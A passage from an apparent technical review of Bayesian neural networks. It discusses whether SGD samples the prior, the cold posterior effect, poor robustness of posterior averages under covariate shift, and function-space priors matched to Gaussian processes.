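The evidence for this trend is weaker than it first appears. Most of the fall in the gap occurred between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the gap widened for one of the six combinations of network and dataset, and for three of the six when gradient descent used small batches of images. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods approach 100% accuracy. Measured as a relative reduction in errors, gradient descent's advantage was larger with 600 images than with 30 for all three networks on MNIST, but smaller for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

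A second, clearer finding is that the test accuracies of the random networks that fit the data concentrate around the peak as the amount of data grows. With 30 images, perfect fits vary widely in test accuracy, but with 600 almost all of them are about equally accurate. The very bad solutions that Gelada and Buckman describe still exist, but with enough data they have little effect on a Bayesian's predictions.

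Dataset size may not fully explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Yang and colleagues studied weights with a low training loss, while Peleg and Hein accepted any network that classified all the training images correctly. Requiring a low loss selects for larger margins, as with Chiang and colleagues' bins. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, also found that the volume hypothesis can fail with little data. But they measured the volume around individual solutions, and point out that solutions with small volumes can together make up most of the total if there are enough of them.

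Pakman and colleagues also use a non-Gaussian prior, in which each weight is −1 or 1. A sum of many such independent weights is nearly normal, so the difference from a Gaussian may be unimportant in the wide layers. It could matter more in the first layer, where each filter has nine weights and so can take only 512 forms.

### Do trained networks follow the prior?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often training and random sampling find particular functions, which is a finer comparison than average accuracy.

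They trained a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network fit every training label. They defined a function as a labelling of 100 test images, so there are about 10³⁰ possible functions. Doubling the number of test images would roughly square the number of runs needed.

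Guess and check was infeasible, so they approximated the posterior with the network's Gaussian-process limit and drew a million samples from that. The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for the trained networks. The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.96% of the Gaussian process's draws and 97.7% of the training runs. The probabilities of these shared functions under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample.

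Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other training methods, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for an LSTM that classified film reviews. They conclude that networks generalise mainly because of the prior, and that the training method has a smaller effect.

Mingard and colleagues offer a loose argument for why gradient descent behaves like this: when some functions occupy vastly more of weight space than others, training from a random point is likely to reach one of the larger ones first. A stricter argument relies on noise. Gradient descent samples the posterior if one adds the right amount of random noise to each step. Ordinary training has some noise because each step uses only a few examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that this noise would have the same effect if it were constant, equally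 strong in every direction and the right overall size. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, and Mingard and colleagues stopped their runs too early for such an argument to apply.

### Objections to the comparison

Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian-process approximation requires infinite width. The networks were wide, but 10,000 examples is a lot for 1,024 units, so the finite network's true posterior could differ from the approximation.

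The approximation also changes what counts as fitting the data. In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1, and the posterior favoured functions whose outputs were close to them. Guess and check only requires outputs with the right sign, so it accepts a network that barely classifies each image correctly. Such a network fits poorly under the approximation, which therefore favours networks with larger margins, as gradient descent does.

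In other experiments, they used the stricter right-or-wrong likelihood, with a further approximation. The correlations were still strong but less exact. In these tests, they calculated posterior probabilities only for functions that training had found, so the comparison could not reveal functions that are common in the posterior but that training never reaches. To check for these, they estimated the probability of randomly chosen labellings with different numbers of errors. Almost all labellings get about half the test images wrong, but the estimated probability fell so steeply as errors increased that the accurate labellings still had most of the total probability.

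The close match for so many functions is also less impressive than it looks. Mingard and colleagues report that each test image has its own probability of being misclassified and that errors on different images are nearly independent, so multiplying these probabilities predicts how often each combination of errors occurs. If the two methods agree on which few images are hard, and roughly how hard they are, they will agree on hundreds of functions.

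The agreement was much worse when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. Trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs.

Training settings also affect the error. With Adam, raising the number of images per step from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the prior was the same. Mingard and colleagues treat such effects as fine-tuning, which is reasonable for explaining why the error isn't 50%, but more than doubling the error is a large effect for someone choosing between two working classifiers.

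### When training and the posterior disagree

If gradient descent generalises better than random networks that fit the data, it must have a useful bias of its own. The success of ordinary neural networks is then weak evidence for the Gaussian weight prior, because part of that success comes from gradient descent, which exact Bayesian inference doesn't use. But this doesn't make the prior bad. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, the prior accounts for the rise from 50% to 82.8%, and gradient descent adds the rest.

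The posterior can also be more accurate than gradient descent when the two disagree. With the randomised labels, copying gradient descent more closely would have made the Bayesian predictions worse. Two methods can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Gradient descent is a convenient benchmark, but whether a prior generalises depends on how the posterior's predictions compare with the truth.

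These experiments also measure the accuracy of individual networks, whereas a Bayesian predicts by averaging over all the networks in the posterior. With two classes and equally weighted votes, the average is wrong about an image only if at least half the networks are. Peleg and Hein's networks were 82.8% accurate on average, so 17.2% of the individual predictions were wrong. The average could then be wrong on as many as 34.4% of images, if the mistakes fall on the same ones, or on none, if the mistakes are spread out. So we can't tell from the 82.8% whether exact Bayesian prediction would have beaten the 96.3% of gradient descent.

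## Bayesian inference with Gaussian weight priors on real data

If the function prior is good and the inference is accurate, predictions averaged over the posterior should do well on real tasks. Guess and check needs too many draws to test this with thousands of training examples, so researchers use samplers that move through weight space and spend more time in regions with more posterior probability.

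### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, applied Bayesian inference to two ordinary networks, with a standard normal prior on every weight. One was ResNet-20, a convolutional network with residual connections, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The other was a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and LSTM layers and classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In both cases, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained by gradient descent.

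The predictions improved when Wenzel and colleagues sharpened the posterior by sampling from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is a temperature and T = 1 gives Bayes' rule. At T = 0.1, the result is the posterior we would get if every training example appeared ten times and the prior variance were a tenth as large. As T approaches 0, only the peak remains. A posterior with T below 1 is called a cold posterior. ResNet-20 did much better at temperatures below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 the average beat gradient descent. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

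Other researchers had already used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

If the labels came from a function drawn from the prior, with the noise the likelihood describes, no other temperature could beat T = 1 on average. A better result at T = 0.01 therefore means something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling.

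To test the sampler, Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the prior of small networks with ten units per layer. On these data, T = 1 was best with both their fast sampler and a slower, more exact one. So the sampler alone doesn't create the effect, at least in networks this small. For the large networks, they compared the sampler's statistics with their known correct values and varied the number of examples per step, and the effect remained.

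They also checked whether sampling destroys some benefit of the starting weights that gradient descent preserves. They trained a ResNet-20, ran the sampler on its weights for 500 passes through the data, and then trained it again. It returned to its original accuracy.

### What random ResNets predict

Wenzel and colleagues then ran a prior predictive check. They drew random weights for ResNet-20 and averaged each network's predicted class probabilities over all the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical random network gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. These classes differed between networks, so the average over 100 networks was close to even. Under this prior, then, nearly all images probably belong to the same few classes, though which classes is uncertain. Wenzel and colleagues call the prior poor because nobody believes this about CIFAR-10.

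Wilson and Izmailov reply that the preference for one class is an artefact of the output scale. Large weights saturate the softmax, so random networks with large weights favour one class much more strongly than those with small weights. With a weight standard deviation of 0.24, which corresponds to a common L2 penalty, their random networks spread the probability over the classes reasonably well. They also tested a prior with a variance of 10, which is clearly too broad. In posterior samples after 10, 100 and 1,000 training images, the strong preference for one class soon faded.

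If a network gives every class but one a probability of at most 0.001 for every image, its likelihood on ten images, one from each class, is at most 0.001⁹, or 10⁻²⁷. Almost any network with less confident predictions fits these images better.

The point about small weights is weaker, because shrinking all the outputs in proportion brings the class probabilities closer together but doesn't change which class is most probable. Wilson and Izmailov measured a correlation of about 0.9 between a random PreResNet-20's outputs for different photographs, so the top class would often be the same for many photographs at any output scale. But training can easily remove a preference that all images share. Generalisation depends on how the outputs vary between images once the shared part is removed, and the class averages don't measure this variation.

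The output scale doesn't explain the cold posterior effect either. Wenzel and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several prior variances, and the best temperature was far below 1 for every one. With a variance of 0.001, performance was poor at every temperature. In fully connected networks, the cold posterior effect grew with width and depth.

### Sampling with far more computation

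In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used a more accurate sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is low where the posterior density is high. The sampler gives the particle a random push, simulates its path for a while, and then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for errors in the simulation. Every step along the path uses the entire training set.

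For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps. Three separate runs, called chains, produced 720 usable samples on 512 specialised processors. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes of ordinary training, which is too much for practical use, but the results show what the prior does when inference is about as accurate as anyone can make it.

Izmailov and colleagues tested a variant of ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on versions damaged in 16 ways, such as by noise, blur or fog. They computed the Bayesian average at temperature T = 1.

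| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, damaged images | Same predicted class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) |
| One network trained by gradient descent | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Average of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Simple noisy gradient sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
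| Wenzel and colleagues' type of sampler | 87.5% | 73.4% | 91.0% |

On ordinary images, the Bayesian average had the highest accuracy, without any cooling. It was somewhat underconfident, whereas the single network was very overconfident. On IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of all the temperatures tried.

The most accurate sampler predicted best on ordinary images, which counts against Gelada and Buckman's conjecture that approximations make up for a useless posterior. But on damaged images it predicted worst, and the rougher approximations did much better.

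Izmailov and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the standard practice of showing a network randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Their Bayesian average therefore beat gradient descent only among networks trained without augmentation (which also saw about 9,000 fewer training images). Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet-20, trained with augmentation, reached 92.2%, higher than any result in the table.

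The choice of weight prior made little difference. Performance was good over a wide range of Gaussian variances. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the weight prior. Their ResNet contains normalisation layers, which undo many changes in weight scale, so some of this insensitivity comes from the network's design.

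They suggest another reason why very broad priors do no harm. Each sampled network may assign almost all its probability to one answer, but the average over networks can still be spread across several. If 70 of 100 networks assign nearly 100% probability to a photograph showing a cat, and the other 30 assign nearly 100% to a dog, the average probability of a cat is about 70%.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

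No one can prove that a sampler has found every important region of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues used a standard check that compares the variance of the pooled samples with the variance within each chain. If the chains have explored the same distribution, the ratio is close to 1. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Most individual weights also passed, but some had very large ratios, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space.

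Bushnaq objects to this in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. Chains could agree on their predictions and still visit regions of weight space in the wrong proportions. Bushnaq suspects that the chains spent too much time in small regions, which tend to contain complex functions that generalise badly, and too little in the large regions that contain simple functions.

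As the objection says, agreement between predictions doesn't guarantee correct sampling. All three chains could have missed the same large region, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge. However, the chains can disagree about the weights even when sampling hasn't failed. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so two chains that start on opposite sides of a swap and never make it will have different weights, but both can give the right predictions.

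In the long run, the accept-or-reject step makes the time the chains spend in each region proportional to its posterior probability. This prevents the other problem Bushnaq imagines, in which chains jump quickly between regions without staying long enough in the big ones. The more realistic danger is that the chains never reached some regions.

On ordinary test images, the Bayesian networks generalised better than networks trained by gradient descent, by six percentage points, although Bushnaq had been suspicious partly because they seemed to generalise worse. They lost this advantage only on damaged images, where Bayes' rule offers no guarantee because the training data came from a different distribution.

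### Explanations that don't blame the prior

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the effect disappeared.

The reason is how augmentation changes the likelihood. Suppose each photograph has K versions and the sampler sees a random one each time. On average, it then works with the likelihood

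p(y | x₁, w)^(1/K) × … × p(y | x_K, w)^(1/K)

so each version counts as only 1/K of an observation. If the versions were really K separate photographs, each should count in full, and raising the likelihood to the power K would correct this. That is what a temperature of 1/K does. The versions are not independent, so the right correction is presumably smaller. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, credit Kapoor and colleagues (2022) with showing that this undercounting makes Bayesian networks fit the training data too loosely.

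Augmentation can't fully explain why cooling helps, because the original IMDB experiment showed the effect without it. Izmailov and colleagues found no such effect on IMDB, but they had changed both the sampler and the prior variance, from 1 to 1/40, so it is unclear which change mattered. Marek and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Nabarro and colleagues, who built augmentation into the model in a more principled way and still found that cooling helped.

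Wilson and Izmailov offered another explanation, that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior under a different likelihood. This works for regression with Gaussian noise, where raising the likelihood to the power 1/T has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the noise variance by T. Wenzel and colleagues rejected the argument because it fails for classification, where class probabilities raised to that power generally don't sum to 1. For example, T = 1/2 squares the probabilities. The squares of 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 0.5, and the squares of 0.9 and 0.1 sum to 0.82. Dividing by the sum would restore a proper likelihood but would also change the posterior, because the sum depends on the weights.

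Aitchison (2021) proposes that the missing probability is the chance that an image was excluded from the dataset. The makers of datasets such as CIFAR-10 kept only images with clear labels, often requiring several people to agree. Suppose two people label each photograph independently, and the dataset includes it only if they choose the same label. If each person chooses the label y with probability p, both choose it with probability p², which is the cold likelihood for T = 1/2. In the example with two equally likely classes, the missing 0.5 is the probability that the two people disagree and the photograph is thrown away.

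On this account, ordinary Bayesian networks assume that the labels are noisier than they are, and cooling corrects the mistake. However, Izmailov and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, even though the labels are just as clean. Curation may still contribute to the effect, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause it alone.

Approximate inference can also be at fault. The popular mean-field variational method replaces the posterior with the closest distribution in which all weights are independent Gaussians. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, with Gaussian noise and tanh or similar activations, the best such approximation for an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as the prior, whatever the data.

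The method balances fit to the data against a penalty for moving away from the prior. Coker and colleagues show that the penalty for the best approximation stays within a fixed bound, however wide the network is. This bound limits how far the approximation can shift the average prediction from the prior's, and the limit shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the width. In one example with training labels of −1 and 1, the average prediction stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's when the network had more than 1,000 hidden units. The true posterior instead converges to that of a Gaussian process, which does learn from the data.

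Cooling a variational posterior reduces the penalty, and may therefore just correct a defect of the approximation. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, and it can't explain Wenzel and colleagues' results because those came from a sampler.

### Explanations that blame the prior

Wenzel and colleagues thought the prior was the most likely cause, though there might be others. If they were right, a better weight prior should make cooling unnecessary. Fortuin and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. They trained networks by gradient descent without an L2 penalty and examined the distribution of the resulting weights. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. In convolutional networks, the weights within each filter were correlated, as mentioned earlier.

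They built these features into new priors. The heavy-tailed ones were Laplace and Student-t distributions, which allow many weights near zero and a few large ones. The correlated prior was also Gaussian, but two weights in the same filter had a correlation of exp(−d), where d is the distance between their positions. The correlation is 0.37 for adjacent weights and 0.24 for diagonal neighbours.

| Network and data | Heavy-tailed priors | Correlated Gaussian prior |
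| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | lower error at T = 1, and cooling no longer helps | not tested |
| Convolutional, digits and clothing | mostly higher error than a Gaussian, but cooling doesn't help | slightly lower error, and cooling still helps |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | less benefit from cooling, but worse performance | lower error, especially at low temperatures, so cooling helps more |

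The results for fully connected networks are the best evidence that a bad prior can cause the cold posterior effect. Changing only the prior improved their predictions at T = 1 and removed the benefit of cooling.

The other rows show that the size of the cold posterior effect is a poor measure of a prior's quality. The effect is the gap between the results at T = 1 and at the best lower temperature, so a prior can close the gap by making cold posteriors worse. The heavy-tailed priors did this in convolutional networks, where all the priors performed about equally well at T = 1. The correlated prior improved the ResNet's performance but widened the gap.

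Fortuin and colleagues' ResNet also used data augmentation. Without it, the effect almost vanished, as in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments. But Fortuin and colleagues note that this doesn't fully rule out the prior as a cause. Someone who trains a network on shifted copies of a photograph believes that shifting doesn't change the label, and one could argue that this belief belongs in the prior instead of in extra data.

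Training on less data also tests the prior, because the prior then has more influence relative to the likelihood. Marek and colleagues report that Noci and colleagues (2021) trained on progressively smaller subsets of a dataset and found that the cold posterior effect became stronger, which suggests a problem with the prior. Wenzel and colleagues' results with little data were mixed. The Bayesian average at T = 1 became much worse than gradient descent on IMDB but held up better on CIFAR-10.

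Marek and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, using Gaussian priors of different widths, and measured how confident the networks' predictions were. The prior's width determined the confidence of random networks drawn from the prior, but had almost no effect on the confidence of networks drawn from the posterior. At T = 1, the posterior networks' confidence was always low. With a cold posterior, it could reach 99% even when random networks gave every class about the same probability. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that one can learn little about the posterior from the class probabilities of random networks. It also explains why changing the Gaussian's variance didn't help.

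A prior that directly rewards confident predictions on the training images raised test accuracy at T = 1 from 89% to almost 94%, close to that of a cold posterior. Changing the prior can therefore give the same improvement as sharpening the likelihood, so success with one change doesn't prove that the other part of the model was at fault.

### The dispute since 2024

Marek and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect has several causes, all of which make the posterior underfit the training data. They cite a proof by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) that if cooling helps, the posterior at T = 1 must be underfitting, though the proof does not explain why it underfits.

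Later work still treats the prior as a possible reason that colder posteriors perform better. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions. It compared five temperatures on a set of simple video games, with 50 runs each, and colder posteriors clearly performed better. People don't label the data in this setting, so label curation can't be the reason. An agent also starts with very little data, which gives a bad prior more influence. The paper also mentions a theoretical result that temperature stops affecting predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample.

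*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to doubt both the inference methods and the priors. It cites evidence that the effect depends on the architecture and persists in some models without augmentation. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (October 2026) studies the question for variational inference in linear networks, a case simple enough to analyze exactly.

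This would not alarm Wilson and Izmailov, who argue that every model is wrong in some way and that it would be surprising if T = 1 were ever exactly the best setting. Their argument is a reasonable defence of cooling as a practical tool. But someone who needs T = 0.01 to get good predictions is in effect counting each example a hundred times, and can hardly claim that the original prior and likelihood described their beliefs.

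### Pixels that are always black

The poor results on damaged images have a clearer cause, and the prior is plainly responsible. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced the poor results to directions in which the training inputs never vary.

MNIST digits are the simplest case, because the pixels in the corners are black in every image. Each unit in the first hidden layer of a fully connected network computes a sum

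w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

and applies the activation to it. If pixel k is black in all the training images, x_k is always 0. The weight w_k then has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood does not depend on it. Write u for all the other weights. Since the prior makes w_k independent of u,

p(w_k, u | D) = p(D | u) p(u) p(w_k) / p(D) = p(u | D) p(w_k)

The posterior for w_k is the same as its prior, and a million more images with black corners wouldn't change that.

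This does no harm as long as the corners stay black. But if a test image has brightness c at corner pixel k, the unit's sum changes by c × w_k, where w_k is a random draw from the prior. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and 100 such pixels have a brightness of 0.5, the total change is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.

Ordinary training with an L2 penalty avoids the problem. Its single solution, the peak of the posterior, has w_k = 0 because the data don't constrain w_k and the prior density is highest at zero. The pixel therefore has no effect on the network's output.

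Averaging over the posterior would cancel the noise in a linear model, since the random weights are as often negative as positive. A ReLU unit, however, replaces negative sums with 0 and keeps positive ones, so the noise raises its average output. If its sum was 0 before, noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises that average from 0 to about 2. The later layers then receive values unlike any from training.

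The same thing happens whenever the inputs obey a linear rule. Suppose two pixels are always equal. Their contribution to the sum is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

On the training images the last term is always 0, so the data don't constrain w₁ − w₂ directly. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, the sum and difference of two weights are independent, so learning the sum gives no information about the difference. When the two pixels differ in a test image, this random difference between the weights affects the prediction.

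Small datasets always have directions in which the inputs do not vary. A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers, can differ in at most 999 independent directions. The first-layer weights of a fully connected network therefore keep their prior along at least 2,073 directions. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed that Bayesian networks can do worse than the single best-fit solution when there is very little training data.

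A convolutional network applies its filters at every position, so a black corner causes no problem. But each filter covers only a small patch, and if all the patches in the training images satisfy the same linear equation, the argument applies to them too. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal, so patches hardly vary in some directions, and random noise adds variation in those directions.

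### How much accuracy it costs

With ResNet-20 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the Bayesian average did badly on pixelated CIFAR-10 images. At the strongest pixelation, it classified 44% of the images correctly, compared with 69% for the single best-fit solution. On ordinary test images, it was more accurate than the best-fit solution by more than 5 percentage points.

Smaller convolutional networks sometimes did even worse. After training on MNIST, a Bayesian network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing on digits with added fog or brightness, while an average of ten ordinarily trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian networks scored almost 20 points below the best-fit solution. They did much better on shifted, rotated or rescaled digits, which mostly preserve the linear rules.

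Two further measurements support the explanation. In directions where the training images hardly vary, the sampled first-layer weights followed almost exactly their prior distribution, whereas the best-fit weights were close to zero. Adding noise to test images only in those directions hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the best-fit solution. Noise in the directions with the most variation hurt both about equally.

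This also explains why rougher approximations did better on damaged images. Averaging separately trained networks means averaging near-best-fit solutions, which all set the irrelevant weights close to zero. Gelada and Buckman's suspicion that approximations hide the prior's faults is therefore correct for damaged images, though not for ordinary test images.

The remedies for the cold posterior effect don't fix the problem. Laplace and Student-t priors leave unused weights random, as Gaussian priors do. A temperature of 0.01 shrank those weights, but it improved results only slightly overall and made some kinds of damage worse.

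### A prior that takes the inputs into account

An isotropic Gaussian says that a corner pixel is as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit. Few people believe that, and in this case the data can never correct it. Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior that gives small weights to directions in which the inputs don't vary. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs after subtracting their mean. The weights of each first-layer unit get the prior

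N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance s², the weights have variance αs² + ε. For a pixel that is always black, s² is 0 and only ε remains, so the weight stays close to zero in every sample from the posterior. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the image patches that the filters see. The other layers keep their ordinary Gaussian priors.

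This prior uses only the inputs from the data, not the labels. Bayes' rule for predicting labels already takes the inputs as given, so the prior can depend on them.

With the new prior, a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 became more robust to most kinds of image corruption, especially noise, and performed about as well as an average of trained networks. But the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than the best-fit solution on images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST improved little until the researchers also constrained the sum of the weights in each filter. Changing the first layer's prior leaves a similar problem deeper in the network. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every training image, its outgoing weights keep their prior and add noise when a new input activates the unit.

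## Choosing the function prior directly

One can start with a distribution over functions that seems reasonable and look for a weight prior that reproduces it, rather than choosing a weight prior and finding out which functions it produces.

The target is usually a Gaussian process, because its kernel is easy to interpret. A popular choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

K(x, x′) = α² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/l²)

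The amplitude α is the standard deviation of the function's value at any input, and the lengthscale l sets how quickly the function varies. With l = 0.6, the function's values have a correlation of 0.78 at inputs 0.3 apart, but only 0.02 at inputs 1.2 apart. Someone who knows roughly how fast a quantity varies can choose l, but would struggle to turn that knowledge into a variance for the weights in a network's third layer.

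### Fitting the weight prior to a target

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, tune the weight prior until random networks resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. In the simplest version the weights stay Gaussian, and each layer has one adjustable variance for its weights and one for its biases. The procedure repeats four steps:

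1. Choose the inputs at which to compare functions. For tabular data, they used 100 points, of which 70% were training inputs and the rest random points from the input range.
2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 random networks, and record their values at these inputs.
3. Train a small helper network that turns each list of values into one number. Its average output should differ as much as possible between the two groups, but it may not change faster than its input does.
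4. Adjust the variances in the weight prior to reduce this difference.

The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference such a helper could find. It is also the smallest average distance the values in one group would have to move to match the other group. If the network's output at a single input and the target are both Gaussian with mean zero, and their standard deviations are s and 1, the distance is about 0.8 × |s − 1|.

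The tuning uses the training inputs but not their labels. Tran and colleagues then sample the posterior as usual, with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that uses small batches of data.

They compared the tuned priors with a fixed Gaussian that gives every weight a variance of 1. (Their networks divide each sum by the square root of the number of inputs, so this Gaussian does not produce the enormous outputs described in the section on weight scale.) They also tried a hierarchical prior, in which each layer's variance is itself unknown and can change with the data. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

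| Method | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG-16 (a larger convolutional network) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed Gaussian | 74.7% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Fixed Gaussian, cold posterior | 74.1% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian matched to a Gaussian process | 75.2% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
| Hierarchical, not matched | 75.2% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Hierarchical, matched to a Gaussian process | 76.5% | 88.2% | 87.0% |
| Average of five trained networks | 71.1% | 87.8% | 82.0% |

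Matching improved the Gaussian prior by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points and the hierarchical prior by about 1 point. But switching from the fixed Gaussian to the unmatched hierarchical prior helped at least as much as matching the Gaussian did, and far more for VGG-16. Much of the fixed Gaussian's weakness therefore seems to come from fixing each layer's scale in advance, which a hierarchical prior avoids without requiring a choice of distribution over functions.

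On damaged CIFAR-10 images, PreResNet-20 with the matched hierarchical prior was more accurate than the average of trained networks at every level of damage. The matched priors also gave the best predictions on most of the small regression datasets tested.

Tran and colleagues write that the default, a fixed Gaussian prior on the weights, is "not always problematic", but that it can be, especially in deep networks. They illustrate this with a tanh network whose random functions flatten into horizontal lines as it gets deeper.

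### Is a Gaussian process a better prior?

Wilson and Izmailov warn against making networks imitate familiar Gaussian processes. Neural networks are useful because their inductive biases differ from those of other models, and successful imitation could remove these biases.

The RBF kernel depends only on the distance between two images, so scrambling the pixels in both the same way doesn't change it. The same is true of a fully connected network's prior. A convolutional network whose prior matched this target perfectly would therefore lose everything its connectivity contributes.

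The networks in the table avoided this because they matched the Gaussian process only imperfectly, since changing the variances in each layer leaves the local windows and shared filters in place. The improvement on photographs is therefore unlikely to come from a close resemblance to the Gaussian process. A better-chosen scale for each layer is a more plausible explanation, and it is consistent with the success of the unmatched hierarchical prior.

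The target for CIFAR-10 is also a strange prior belief. Its typical lengthscale was 512, while two photographs are typically about 78 apart if each of the 3,072 pixel values has a variance of 1. The kernel therefore gives their outputs a correlation of 0.98, so a function drawn from this target gives nearly the same class scores to almost every photograph. Wenzel and colleagues had criticised random ResNets for similar behaviour.

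In a prior predictive check on handwritten digits, the tuned LeNet-5 spread its probability evenly over the classes. But Tran and colleagues had chosen a target amplitude of 1 to produce this even spread, and small outputs give fairly even probabilities whether or not the outputs vary between images. Tran and colleagues call their choice of Gaussian processes as targets "essentially heuristic".

The method is easier to defend when the function is a physical quantity, because a lengthscale then has a physical meaning. A geologist, for example, may have a good idea of its value. Agata and Okazaki (2026) estimate how fast seismic waves travel at different places underground, and how easily fluid flows through a material, in *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks*. They tune a weight prior much as Tran and colleagues do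 and report accurate posteriors. They also found it important to add random sine and cosine features of the coordinates to the network, which made Gaussian-process functions easier to represent. Adjusting the weight prior may not be enough if the architecture makes the desired functions hard to produce.

### When the divergence is infinite

Another approach uses the Gaussian process directly as the prior in variational inference, without searching for a weight prior. The penalty for moving away from the prior p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and the approximate posterior q, which is the average of log(q/p) under q. Both q and p are distributions over functions.

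This divergence is usually infinite. Consider a network that can only compute f(x) = wx. Its outputs satisfy f(2) = 2f(1) whatever the weight. A function drawn from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel has probability zero of satisfying this equation. So q puts all its probability on a set of functions that has probability zero under p, and the penalty is infinite.

A larger network has the same problem. If it has N weights, its outputs at more than N inputs lie on a surface with at most N dimensions, while the Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole space. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) shows that, under quite general conditions, the divergence between a Gaussian process and a model with a fixed number of parameters is not a useful objective. Even between two neural networks, the divergence can be ill-defined if their architectures differ.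 Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, credit Wild and colleagues (2022) with showing that the divergence is infinite in most cases of interest.

One direction is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the prior has standard deviation 1 in that direction and q has standard deviation s, both with mean zero. The divergence is

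½(s² − 1 − ln s²)

The KL divergence is 1.8 for s = 0.1 and 6.4 for s = 0.001, and grows without limit as s approaches zero. The Wasserstein distance between the same two distributions never exceeds 0.8 for s below 1, because it depends on how far values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Tran and colleagues' procedure uses the Wasserstein distance, so it avoids this problem.

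Estimating the divergence from a small set of inputs can give a finite number even when the true value is infinite. Cinquin and Bamler think this explains why an earlier method that relied on such estimates was unstable.

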